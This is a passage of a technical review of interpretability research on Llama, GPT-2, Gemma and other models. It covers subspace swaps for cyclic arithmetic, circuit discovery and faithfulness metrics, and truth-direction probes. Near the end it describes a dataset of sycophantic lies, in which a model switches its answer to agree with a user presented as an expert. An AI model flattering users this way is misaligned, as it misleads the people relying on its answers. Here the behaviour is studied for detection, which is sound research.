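The main evidence comes from swaps between tasks at layer 18. Using DAS, Feucht and colleagues found a separate subspace for each task's result, then swapped the combined subspace of two tasks. When the source was "6 + 8 =" and the base was any months question, the model should answer "February". These predictions were right at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks, and for months they were right about as often as Llama's normal answers. Swapping from a months question with a sum of 14 into an addition problem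 made Llama output 14, or sometimes 114. If both kinds of output count as successes, swaps in this direction worked more than 60% of the time, and they never produced a month. Months questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, though both mean March. Because these swaps cross tasks, they test whether the tasks share an encoding as well as a role.

Llama seems to represent the sum $s$ by its place on several circles at once. On a circle with period $T$, the angle is

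$$\theta_T = \frac{2\pi s}{T}, \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}$$

The number 14 is four tenths of a turn around the circle with period 10 and seven tenths around the one with period 20. "Base-10" refers to these periods, and the account doesn't require a component that holds the carry. It may also explain the strange answer 114, because all six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

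Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain sums and used them to steer the answers to the other tasks. The steering worked on average, but only after they enlarged the signal tenfold, and it largely failed on some prompts.

They also identified 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of the total there, that write to the subspace for the sum. Each belongs to a cluster that handles one period. The table shows Llama's accuracy when they switched off these neurons, or all the others in that MLP:

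| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

Llama also did worse on other wordings without these neurons. Its accuracy fell from 41% to 22% on a question about a deadline, and from 19% to 13% on one about a baby's due date. These drops are less informative than those in the table because Llama did poorly on both questions even with the neurons.

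This is fairly strong evidence that one mechanism serves several tasks, though only for one model and for questions that count forwards. It is also compatible with much of what Nikankin and colleagues found. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only those two shifts probability to neighbouring answers. Examined individually, these neurons look like heuristics. Feucht and colleagues add that different neurons handle different periods, and that their outputs combine into angles that identify the sum.

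However, the mechanism differs between tasks. Just before the MLP, DAS could swap the starting point and the number of steps separately in the cyclic tasks, with an IIA of at least 93%. For plain sums, it reached only 62% and 64% for the two operands. So the result of the addition seems to take the same form across tasks, but the inputs may take different forms.

### When a variable holds only for a group of prompts

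A variable that applies only to some prompts can still be invariant across those prompts. "The position of the pair controls the answer when the pair is near either end of the list" is a definite claim about untested prompts, and an engineer can check in advance whether a new prompt qualifies. The claim doesn't cover swaps between groups of prompts, though, since their encodings may differ. Sometimes a richer model makes the groups unnecessary, as the formula with three mechanisms does by letting their weights vary with position.

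The claim becomes much weaker if the group is described only as "the prompts on which the model works", because any imperfect variable works on some prompts. Still, chance alone would not produce large groups. Li and colleagues swapped between 512 list prompts. If the 24% of pairs that succeeded had been scattered at random, the largest group without a failure would have had only seven or eight members. The four positions they found would cover about 200 prompts if the questions were spread evenly over the ten positions.

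A large group can be uninformative for another reason, as Li and colleagues' third task shows. They used the version of DAS meant to change a city's language while leaving its other attributes alone. In Llama-3.1 8B, the resulting subspace had an IIA of only 14.3%. After grouping, IIA was about 98% within both the English-speaking and the Spanish-speaking cities. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would produce the same groups and also score highly within them. Li and colleagues infer that the subspace separates a few major languages without capturing language in general, but the high scores within groups don't show that it separates even those.

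The problem is milder in the logic task. In the group where $a \wedge b$ is true, $y$ is always true, so no swap should change it. In the other group, $y$ varies with $c$, so a high score is informative. A high score is also informative for the list prompts, where most swaps within the group should change the answer.

Researchers can also make a claim too easy to support by adjusting the variable instead of the prompts. Feucht and colleagues could not tell which numbers Llama assigns to the weekdays. They counted Monday as 5 to make the swaps between sums and weekdays work, but steering gave the most consistent results with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this messy and rely on the ablations for their claim about weekdays. With seven possible starting points, choosing the best one after seeing the results makes some agreement likely by chance, so the weekday swaps are weaker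 evidence than the month swaps, where January was 1 from the start.

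## Whether circuits carry over to new prompts

Feucht and colleagues located Llama's subspace for the sum before they looked for the neurons that write to it. Many studies of mechanisms work in the opposite order. Researchers pick a behaviour, such as completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and look for a small part of the network, called a circuit, that can produce it. They then work out what each piece does. The prompts they use influence which circuit they find at every step of the search.

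### How researchers find a circuit

Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can treat each pair of an earlier and a later component as a separate connection, or edge, and change what the later one receives from the earlier one while leaving the rest alone. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2 1B. A typical search has four steps:

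1. Collect prompts that call for the behaviour, and pair each with an altered prompt that lacks the clue to the answer. For "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the altered prompt might have Tom give the drink, so that no name occurs twice.
2. Score each edge. Run the original prompt, replace what the edge carries with what it carries on the altered prompt, and record how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. Average over the prompts.
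3. Keep the edges with the highest scores, up to a chosen number or above a chosen threshold.
4. Test the circuit by running the original prompts with everything outside it replaced. Faithfulness is usually the share of the model's preference that survives.

Doing the second step literally takes separate runs for every edge. Wu and Barez report that a method of this kind needed about five hours on one GPU for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large. Most recent work uses *attribution patching*, which estimates all the scores at once and took under ten seconds. If a component has activation $a(x)$ on the original prompt and $a(x')$ on the altered one, and $M$ measures the model's preference, the score is

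$$\text{score} = \big(a(x) - a(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

This is the size of the change multiplied by how strongly the preference responds to a small change. It is exact only if the preference changes in proportion, so some versions average the slope over several points between the two prompts. When edges are scored one at a time, two that carry the same information may each score close to zero, because removing either leaves the other in place.

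The altered prompt largely determines which function the circuit is found to perform. On multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the high-scoring edges are those that relate the question to the options. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark instead changes the option labels from letters to digits, which, according to Wu and Barez, mostly picks out edges that match labels. The search gives no score to anything the two prompts have in common. For example, both versions of the shop sentence call for a name next, so the search misses whatever makes the model produce a name.

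### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit, which consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that they sorted into seven classes. The circuit finds the names in a sentence, drops the repeated one and outputs the other. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads move that information to the end of the sentence, where they make the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

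Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activations of all heads outside it with their averages over sentences containing three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as the difference between the two names' log-probabilities.

That figure depends on seemingly minor choices in how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test while varying these choices. Replacing individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score, and the median went well above 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Using values from single altered prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing activations at every token. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

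The score also depends on whether the preferences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the score is 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

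The scores behind the average also vary widely between prompts. For some choices, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the formula divides by the model's preference, which was almost zero on those prompts. GPT-2 Small gets only about 80% of prompts of this kind right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), so the average probably mixes prompts the model solves with prompts it fails. A circuit that matches the model on average may match it on few individual prompts.

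Some of this variation would remain even with better measurement. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries information that the program needs about each character's position. Swapping in the edge's value from another input changes nothing, because this information is the same for every input, so the edge seems unnecessary. But setting the value to zero destroys the information, which makes the edge essential. Even when a network's program is fully known, which edges belong to the circuit depends on the choice of ablation.

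### When both names occur twice

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the indirect object circuit on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. One type inserts "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so an algorithm that drops repeated names has none left to answer with. Another type mentions Mary three times, so an algorithm that drops the most repeated name would wrongly answer "John". They ran 200 prompts of each type.

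| Preference for the right name | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model's odds in favor of "Mary" fall from about 33 to 1 on the original prompts to 3 to 1 when "Mary" occurs three times. The original circuit's odds on those changed prompts are still about 24 to 1.

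The circuit does better than the model because of how researchers test it. In the original prompts, only "John" is repeated, so the circuit contains paths to the repetition-detecting heads from the second "John" but none from the second "Mary". The test replaces everything outside the circuit, which removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too and leaves only "John", the wrong answer, marked as a repeat. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about evenly between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

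Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Whether that is right depends on which of three questions one asks:

- *Do the same components matter?* They do. New searches on the new prompts turned up all 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 edges from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third.
- *Does the old circuit, run alone, still reproduce what the model does?* It does not. Its preference is 1.29 times the model's on one type of prompt and 2.59 times on the other.
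- *Do the parts play the same roles?* Mostly. The heads that suppress a repeated name still do so, but the repeated names now include the right answer, which explains why the model gets worse.

The new circuits are less complete than the original one, with a faithfulness of about 77% compared with the original's 90%. They also don't explain what determines which repeated name the model suppresses. Nainani and colleagues suspect that this depends on a head in layer 2 that attends mostly to whichever name came first, since the model does better when "Mary" precedes "John".

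Models reuse heads for different tasks, as well as for different prompts within one task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect object task with one in which the model reads a description of several coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared most of their components. A head that copies names could also copy colours. A large overlap between the circuits for two wordings of one task therefore does not by itself show that the model uses the same algorithm for both.

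### Sixty-four kinds of addition

A search with a cutoff can also make two circuits look more different than they are, since an edge that just makes the list for one set of prompts may just miss it for another. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, therefore skips the cutoff. A *soft circuit* gives every edge $e$ a number,

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

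where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that edge ablated and $L$ scores its output against the right answer $y$. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all the edges by this number in each and takes the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical. A model is *circuit-stable* on a task if the average correlation between subtasks stays above a chosen level, however one divides the task up (among the divisions under study).

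Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2 2B, with one subtask for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. When subtasks are linked at a correlation of 0.4 or higher, all 64 form one family. At 0.6, they split into about five families: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. Gemma also adds better when the longer number comes first, in some cases by more than 20%. Sun's explanation is that Gemma has not learned that order doesn't matter in addition. If it had, it could swap the numbers and use the same circuit for both orders.

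The match between families and accuracy suggests that the different circuits cause the difference in accuracy, but Sun did not intervene to test this. The correlation also weights every edge's rank equally, though most of Gemma's 79,000 edges probably contribute little to any one sum. A separate comparison of only the 200 highest-scoring edges is more reassuring, because those edges overlapped heavily within a family, and in some cases one circuit contained another. Sun also reports that accuracy falls along a smooth curve as equal-length numbers get longer, with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but the curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only eight lengths.

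A second experiment shows how much the interpretation of such results depends on what the researcher expects. Microsoft's phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator is "not", parentheses never change the answer, but phi-1.5 used significantly different soft circuits for the two forms, and adding parentheses reduced its accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", its circuits differed again, but its accuracy stayed roughly the same. Sun reasonably counts this second difference in the model's favour, because parentheses can now change the answer: "not False and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. But the circuits changed in both cases, so no one could have predicted from the change alone in which case accuracy would drop.

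Sun also had Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B judge statements about sport, with and without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning raised both accuracy and the agreement between soft circuits from five random parts of the dataset. Sun acknowledges that random parts are not real subtasks, so this comparison measures how much a soft circuit varies from sample to sample. Written reasoning also gives each answer many more tokens to average over, which alone might make the scores more stable.

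Two soft circuits can differ and still carry out the same procedure. Sun regards this as a strength of the measure, because a model that keeps duplicate mechanisms for one task should generalise worse. But it means that stability depends only on which edges matter, not on what they do. Sun also did not run the circuit found for one pair of lengths on sums with another pair, which would have tested whether that circuit still reproduces the behaviour.

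### From digits to number words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most direct evidence on changes of format. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 ="), English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish and Italian. Michael Lan and colleagues (2024) had already found a circuit that digits and Spanish number words share. The study by de Varda, Pandey and colleagues is, to their knowledge, the first to use a circuit from one format to predict which individual problems a model will solve in another.

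De Varda and colleagues altered each prompt by swapping plus and minus, so "44 + 22 =" becomes "44 − 22 =". They scored each MLP neuron at the last token by how far it pushes the model from its answer to the altered prompt towards its answer to the original. A neuron that responds only to the 44 and the 22 is equally active for both signs, so it scores zero. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because the models often fail on problems written in number words. The top 1% of neurons on digit problems form the "numeric circuit".

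| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Median correlation of engagement with success, across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

Overlap is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the numeric circuit's neurons are also in the English one. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%. Models with more overlap tend to be better at arithmetic in words, but this may be because larger models both have more overlap and are better at such arithmetic. Thirteen models are too few to separate the two explanations.

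The last column covers single problems. For each one, de Varda and colleagues measured how far the model engaged the numeric circuit by adding up the scores of the circuit's neurons. Accuracy was close to zero on problems with low engagement. It was higher on problems with high engagement, but the model still often got those wrong. They conclude that one can predict failure more confidently than success.

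This asymmetry is plausible, since a model could add correctly and then make a mistake in writing the result as Italian words. But some of it follows from how often the models fail. The median model gets 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so a prediction of failure would usually be right whatever the circuit's engagement. For Llama-3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues also drew samples in which 80% of the answers in each format were right. Engagement of the numeric circuit still correlated with correct answers in words, at 0.30 to 0.38, so the high failure rate does not explain the correlation. The paper reports only correlations for these samples, so it is unclear whether low engagement would still nearly guarantee failure.

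In the same samples, a circuit from any format, not just digits, predicted success in any other format. Even a circuit from Italian problems predicted success on problems written in digits. A numeric circuit built only from problems that Llama got wrong barely predicted success.

"Failing without the numeric circuit" also means failing when these neurons contribute little. Nobody removed them to see whether accuracy in English would drop. Instead, de Varda and colleagues ran the altered prompt with the numeric circuit's neurons set to their values on the original prompt. The further this moved a model back towards its original answer, the more likely that model was to have solved the problem, and the effect was much weaker for random neurons. The neurons therefore do affect answers in words. But both prompts in each pair were in the same format, so the encoding could still differ between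 formats. A stricter test would insert the values from "44 + 22 =" into "forty-four minus twenty-two equals" and check whether the model answers "sixty-six", much as Feucht and colleagues did with sums and months.

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is higher when the prediction is less certain, is an alternative predictor to circuit engagement and requires no access to the model's internals. In Llama, entropy and engagement explained about equal shares of the variation in English (12% and 11%), but entropy explained far more in Spanish (20% versus 5%). Engagement did add information that entropy lacked, and it matched or beat two probes that de Varda and colleagues had trained on digit problems to recognise correct answers.

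### A circuit for a single prompt

The results so far average over many prompts, and the average may not describe any single prompt well. Wu and Barez look for a circuit that explains one answer to one question. On the indirect object task, 1,000-edge circuits that they built from a single prompt recovered less than half of GPT-2 Small's behaviour on that prompt, while a circuit of the same size built from averaged scores recovered about 65% of its behaviour on the whole dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the weaker single-prompt results to noise in the gradients, which averaging reduces, and to scoring edges separately, which ignores how the edges combine.

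They also needed a better measure, because the usual one goes wrong on single prompts, as it did for Miller and colleagues. For a question $q$, an altered version $q'$ and a circuit $C$, theirs is

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

where $L$ is the preference for the right answer. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a circuit loses as much for overshooting the model as for falling short. Applied to the averages from Nainani and colleagues, and assuming no preference between the names on the altered prompts, the original indirect object circuit would score 0.90 on the original prompts, 0.71 when "Mary" occurs twice and 0 when she occurs three times. That seems a more sensible verdict than "259% faithful".

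The search method uses GPT-4o to write nine paraphrases of a question, scores the edges on all ten versions, builds ten circuits, tests each on the original question and keeps the best. On nine subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of Llama-3.2 1B's total, reached an average of about 0.6. Circuits built by scoring edges on the original question alone needed around 200,000 edges to reach the same average. In Llama-3 8B, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the total, reached 0.4 on astronomy questions.

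Picking the best of ten circuits on the same question used for the final score is bound to raise that score. Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, since the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. The higher-scoring circuits were also more useful for reducing gender bias. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 Small strongly favoured "he" or "she", Wu and Barez switched off gender-related features in the best and the worst of each prompt's ten circuits. This reduced the bias by 0.81 on the log-odds scale for the best circuits and by 0.23 for the worst.

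Circuits can differ considerably between prompts for the same task. Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each for an indirect object task: one for the task as a whole, one from a single prompt, and five from other prompts of the same kind. Only 66 edges, or 13% of each circuit, were in all seven. That is still far more than chance would produce, which suggests a common core. More generally, 30 to 50% of the edges in a single-prompt circuit were also in the circuit for the task.

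In Wu and Barez's account, the scores may be too noisy to pick out the right edges on a single prompt, so two prompts can yield different circuits even when GPT-2 handles them the same way. The best circuit for a prompt often came from the scores of a *different* prompt, which fits this explanation.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to comparisons between averaged circuits. The overlap of 0.145 between the circuits for digits and English words would be easier to interpret if we also knew the overlap between circuits for two halves of the digit problems. If the two halves had an overlap of 0.9, the change of format would explain most of the difference between the digit and word circuits, whereas an overlap of 0.3 would mean that much of that difference was noise.

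### The same circuit in another model

Counting shared components makes no sense between models, because nothing in training fixes which head in a layer performs which function. Two copies of a model that start from different random weights may have equivalent heads with different numbers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* proposes comparing circuits by their components' function, position and relations to other components. It also proposes comparing *development*, meaning when in training a component appears, and *configuration*, meaning whether components with the same function occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

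The study's test case is one of the simplest kinds of component, heads that attend to the previous token. The indirect object circuit uses such heads to mark the word after a name. The study covers Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. At each of 16 stages of training, it measures the share of attention that every head gives to the previous token in ten English stories.

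Such heads emerged at about the same time in all four model sizes, after around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens of text. A single curve for all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the attention rose more steeply and to a higher peak. The heads' location was much less regular than their timing. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 for some starting points and layer 4 for others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

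Some of the agreement in timing is to be expected, because any skill that every model learns early in training and then keeps will give similar curves. The models also shared the same design and training data, which made agreement more likely. The paper presents this as a lower bound, because if findings about such a simple head did not carry over between such similar models, there would be little hope for more complex circuits. It argues that such comparisons will still be necessary even if researchers can search each new model for circuits automatically, because they will need a way to tell whether two of the circuits they find are the same.

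Whether these heads carry over to new prompts is still undecided, because the study records only where they attend and does not remove or patch them. Two heads that both attend to the previous token can pass on different information about it.

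## Whether features and directions carry over to new formats and datasets

Researchers can compare the vectors that an attention head outputs on different prompts. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson do this for seven relations between words: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translations, past tenses and plurals. They build both function vectors and concept vectors by adding up the outputs of a few heads, but they choose the heads differently for each type.

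### Two rankings of the same heads

Each prompt contains a few examples and a word to complete, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". The model has to infer the relation from the examples alone, an ability called in-context learning. Opiełka and colleagues wrote every relation in three formats, which were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

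One ranking of the heads uses causal effect. In a scrambled prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", the examples no longer show that the answer should be an antonym. The experimenter replaces one head's output $a$ with its average $\bar a$ over intact prompts and measures how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

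Here $\tilde p$ is the scrambled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives $y$. A head's score is the average of this quantity over scrambled prompts for all relations and formats. Because $\bar a$ averages over prompts with different answers, it can carry the task "give the opposite" but can hardly carry a particular answer such as "dirty".

The other ranking involves no intervention. For each head, Opiełka and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of its outputs for every pair of prompts, which gives a matrix $S_a$. A second matrix $D$ has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 elsewhere. The head's score is the rank correlation between them:

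$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a) = \rho(S_a, D)$$

RSA stands for representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. Two thirds of the pairs that share a relation differ in format, so a head can't score well if it represents antonyms differently in open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

Function vectors use the top heads in the causal ranking, and concept vectors use the top heads in the similarity ranking. The table shows how many heads are at the top of both rankings.

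| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average, and two random sets of 100 would share about ten. Near the top, the two rankings overlap about as much as chance predicts. Further down they overlap more than chance predicts, but mostly on heads that have little effect on the answer, because most heads have a causal effect close to zero.

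The heads with the largest causal effect are therefore not the most invariant ones, but they may still carry something from one format to another. Function vectors for the same relation are almost at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the vectors contain no format-independent representation that a linear method could find. That inference is too strong, because vectors at right angles can still share a component. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles but have the same first coordinate. If the first coordinate held the relation and the second held the format, both vectors would encode the relation in the same way.

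Their own control experiment suggests something of this kind. They inserted head outputs from intact prompts in one format into scrambled prompts in another, for all six combinations of formats in Llama 3.1 70B. Moving the best head's output from multiple-choice prompts to open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, but the gain in the opposite direction was only 0.02. In every combination, some of the five most effective heads were function-vector heads, and none were concept-vector heads.

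### Steering with each kind of vector

Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether adding the vectors to a model's activations changed its answers. They wrote ambiguous prompts that mix three examples of one relation with two examples of translation from English to French. The models tend to continue with the translation. With antonyms and the word "salty", for example, Llama 3.1 70B assigns a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding the vector is supposed to make the models follow the other relation. The table shows which token gained the most probability after each intervention.

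| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector does better than the concept vector when the formats match, but worse when they don't. Across relations and models, concept vectors generally had smaller effects, but those effects changed less with the format.

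Whether the middle row counts as a failure depends on what the vector is meant to do. "Su" is presumably the beginning of "sucré", the French for "sweet", so the function vector carried over the antonym relation along with the language of the prompts it came from. But the vector doesn't seem to be specific to French. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French answers almost as strongly, so it may hold a general signal for a foreign language. The failure is clearer with multiple-choice prompts, where the model produces the opening bracket of an answer such as "(d)" instead of the antonym.

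The best evidence that concept vectors encode a relation independently of language comes from a test in Spanish. Concept vectors taken from English prompts were applied to prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. For "vivo" (alive), the vectors steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, "muerto", and not towards "dead". The model evidently got the antonym relation from the vector and the language from the prompt. Both kinds of vector had weaker effects in this test than in the original one.

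Concept vectors have a serious limitation, which is that they work only if the prompt already contains the relation. Without examples in the prompt, adding them does almost nothing, and they can't repair a scrambled prompt either. The results for antonyms also deserve some caution, because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the strength of the intervention and the number of heads. (For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number was one, so the "vector" there is the output of a single head.)

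They offer two explanations for why a model would have both kinds of head. Concept-vector heads might detect a relation, which function-vector heads then apply. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some features were active whenever a text mentioned capital cities and others only just before the model named one. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads might belong to a backup mechanism that normally has no effect. Switching off the function-vector heads and then the concept-vector heads might distinguish these explanations, since a backup should affect the output only once the main mechanism is off.

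### Directions for truth

A direction that separates true statements from false ones would be more useful than one for antonyms, because it might help people detect when a model writes something that it represents as false. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether one direction does this across datasets. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on several question-answering tasks and concluded that different tasks use subspaces at right angles. Their probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which isn't quite the same as whether a given statement is true. But Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that for Llama-3.1 8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself.

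Two studies help explain the disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied the layer, the difficulty of the task and the wording of the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of truth. Both report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

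| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC without a shift | AUC with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, layers 4 to 10 | "The city of Paris is in France" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" | close to 1 | about 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 25 | Counting how many of two cities are in a country | The same with five cities | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | One of five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |

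(In the second row, 0.82 is the score of a probe trained on the five-city statements.)

The probe in the first row is wrong so consistently that it must have learned something closely related to truth. A direction for "this city and this country go together" would produce this result, since a matching pair makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, the same training data yields a probe that handles negation well. Whether the direction appears to transfer to negated statements therefore depends on whether researchers look at an early layer or a middle one.

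Poulis and colleagues suggest that in the counting task, Llama can judge statements about two cities without counting, by checking two facts and comparing them. This shortcut isn't available with five cities. If they are right, the two-city probe may have found a variable that Llama doesn't use for longer lists, even though the tasks look alike to a person. They caution that harder statements are also longer, so length could account for some of the difference.

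The wording of a prompt can also change the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probes they trained were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements. Probes for differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so the direction seems to depend mostly on whether the prompt asks the model to judge the statement at all. Adding an instruction also improved some transfers. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the prompts contained bare statements, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 when they contained an instruction.

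### Many kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues used statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as judgements about right behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. Their dataset of sycophantic lies was much harder for the probes. It contains science questions that the model first answered one way, then answered differently after reading that the user was an expert who favoured another answer. The control cases use the same question and biography, but the model kept its answer.

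A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one of them, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from very specific to fully general, and that training on one dataset fails to find the general one. This could reconcile the earlier studies, but a direction that works on every dataset may not correspond to a variable in the model. For example, a model might store the truth of factual statements in one coordinate and the honesty of its answers to users in another, with each coordinate at zero when it doesn't apply. A probe that added the two coordinates would work on both datasets, even if no part of the model computed their sum.

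An intervention can help tell these cases apart. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. Directions specific to one dataset raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The effects are small, though, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general one did.

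Ying and colleagues also found a measure that almost perfectly accounts for which probes transfer. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The ordinary cosine leaves out $\Sigma$, so it gives equal weight to every dimension, including those in which the activations hardly vary. For example, two probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposed. But if the two coordinates of the activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01, the measure above gives 0.83, and the two probes would score most statements similarly.

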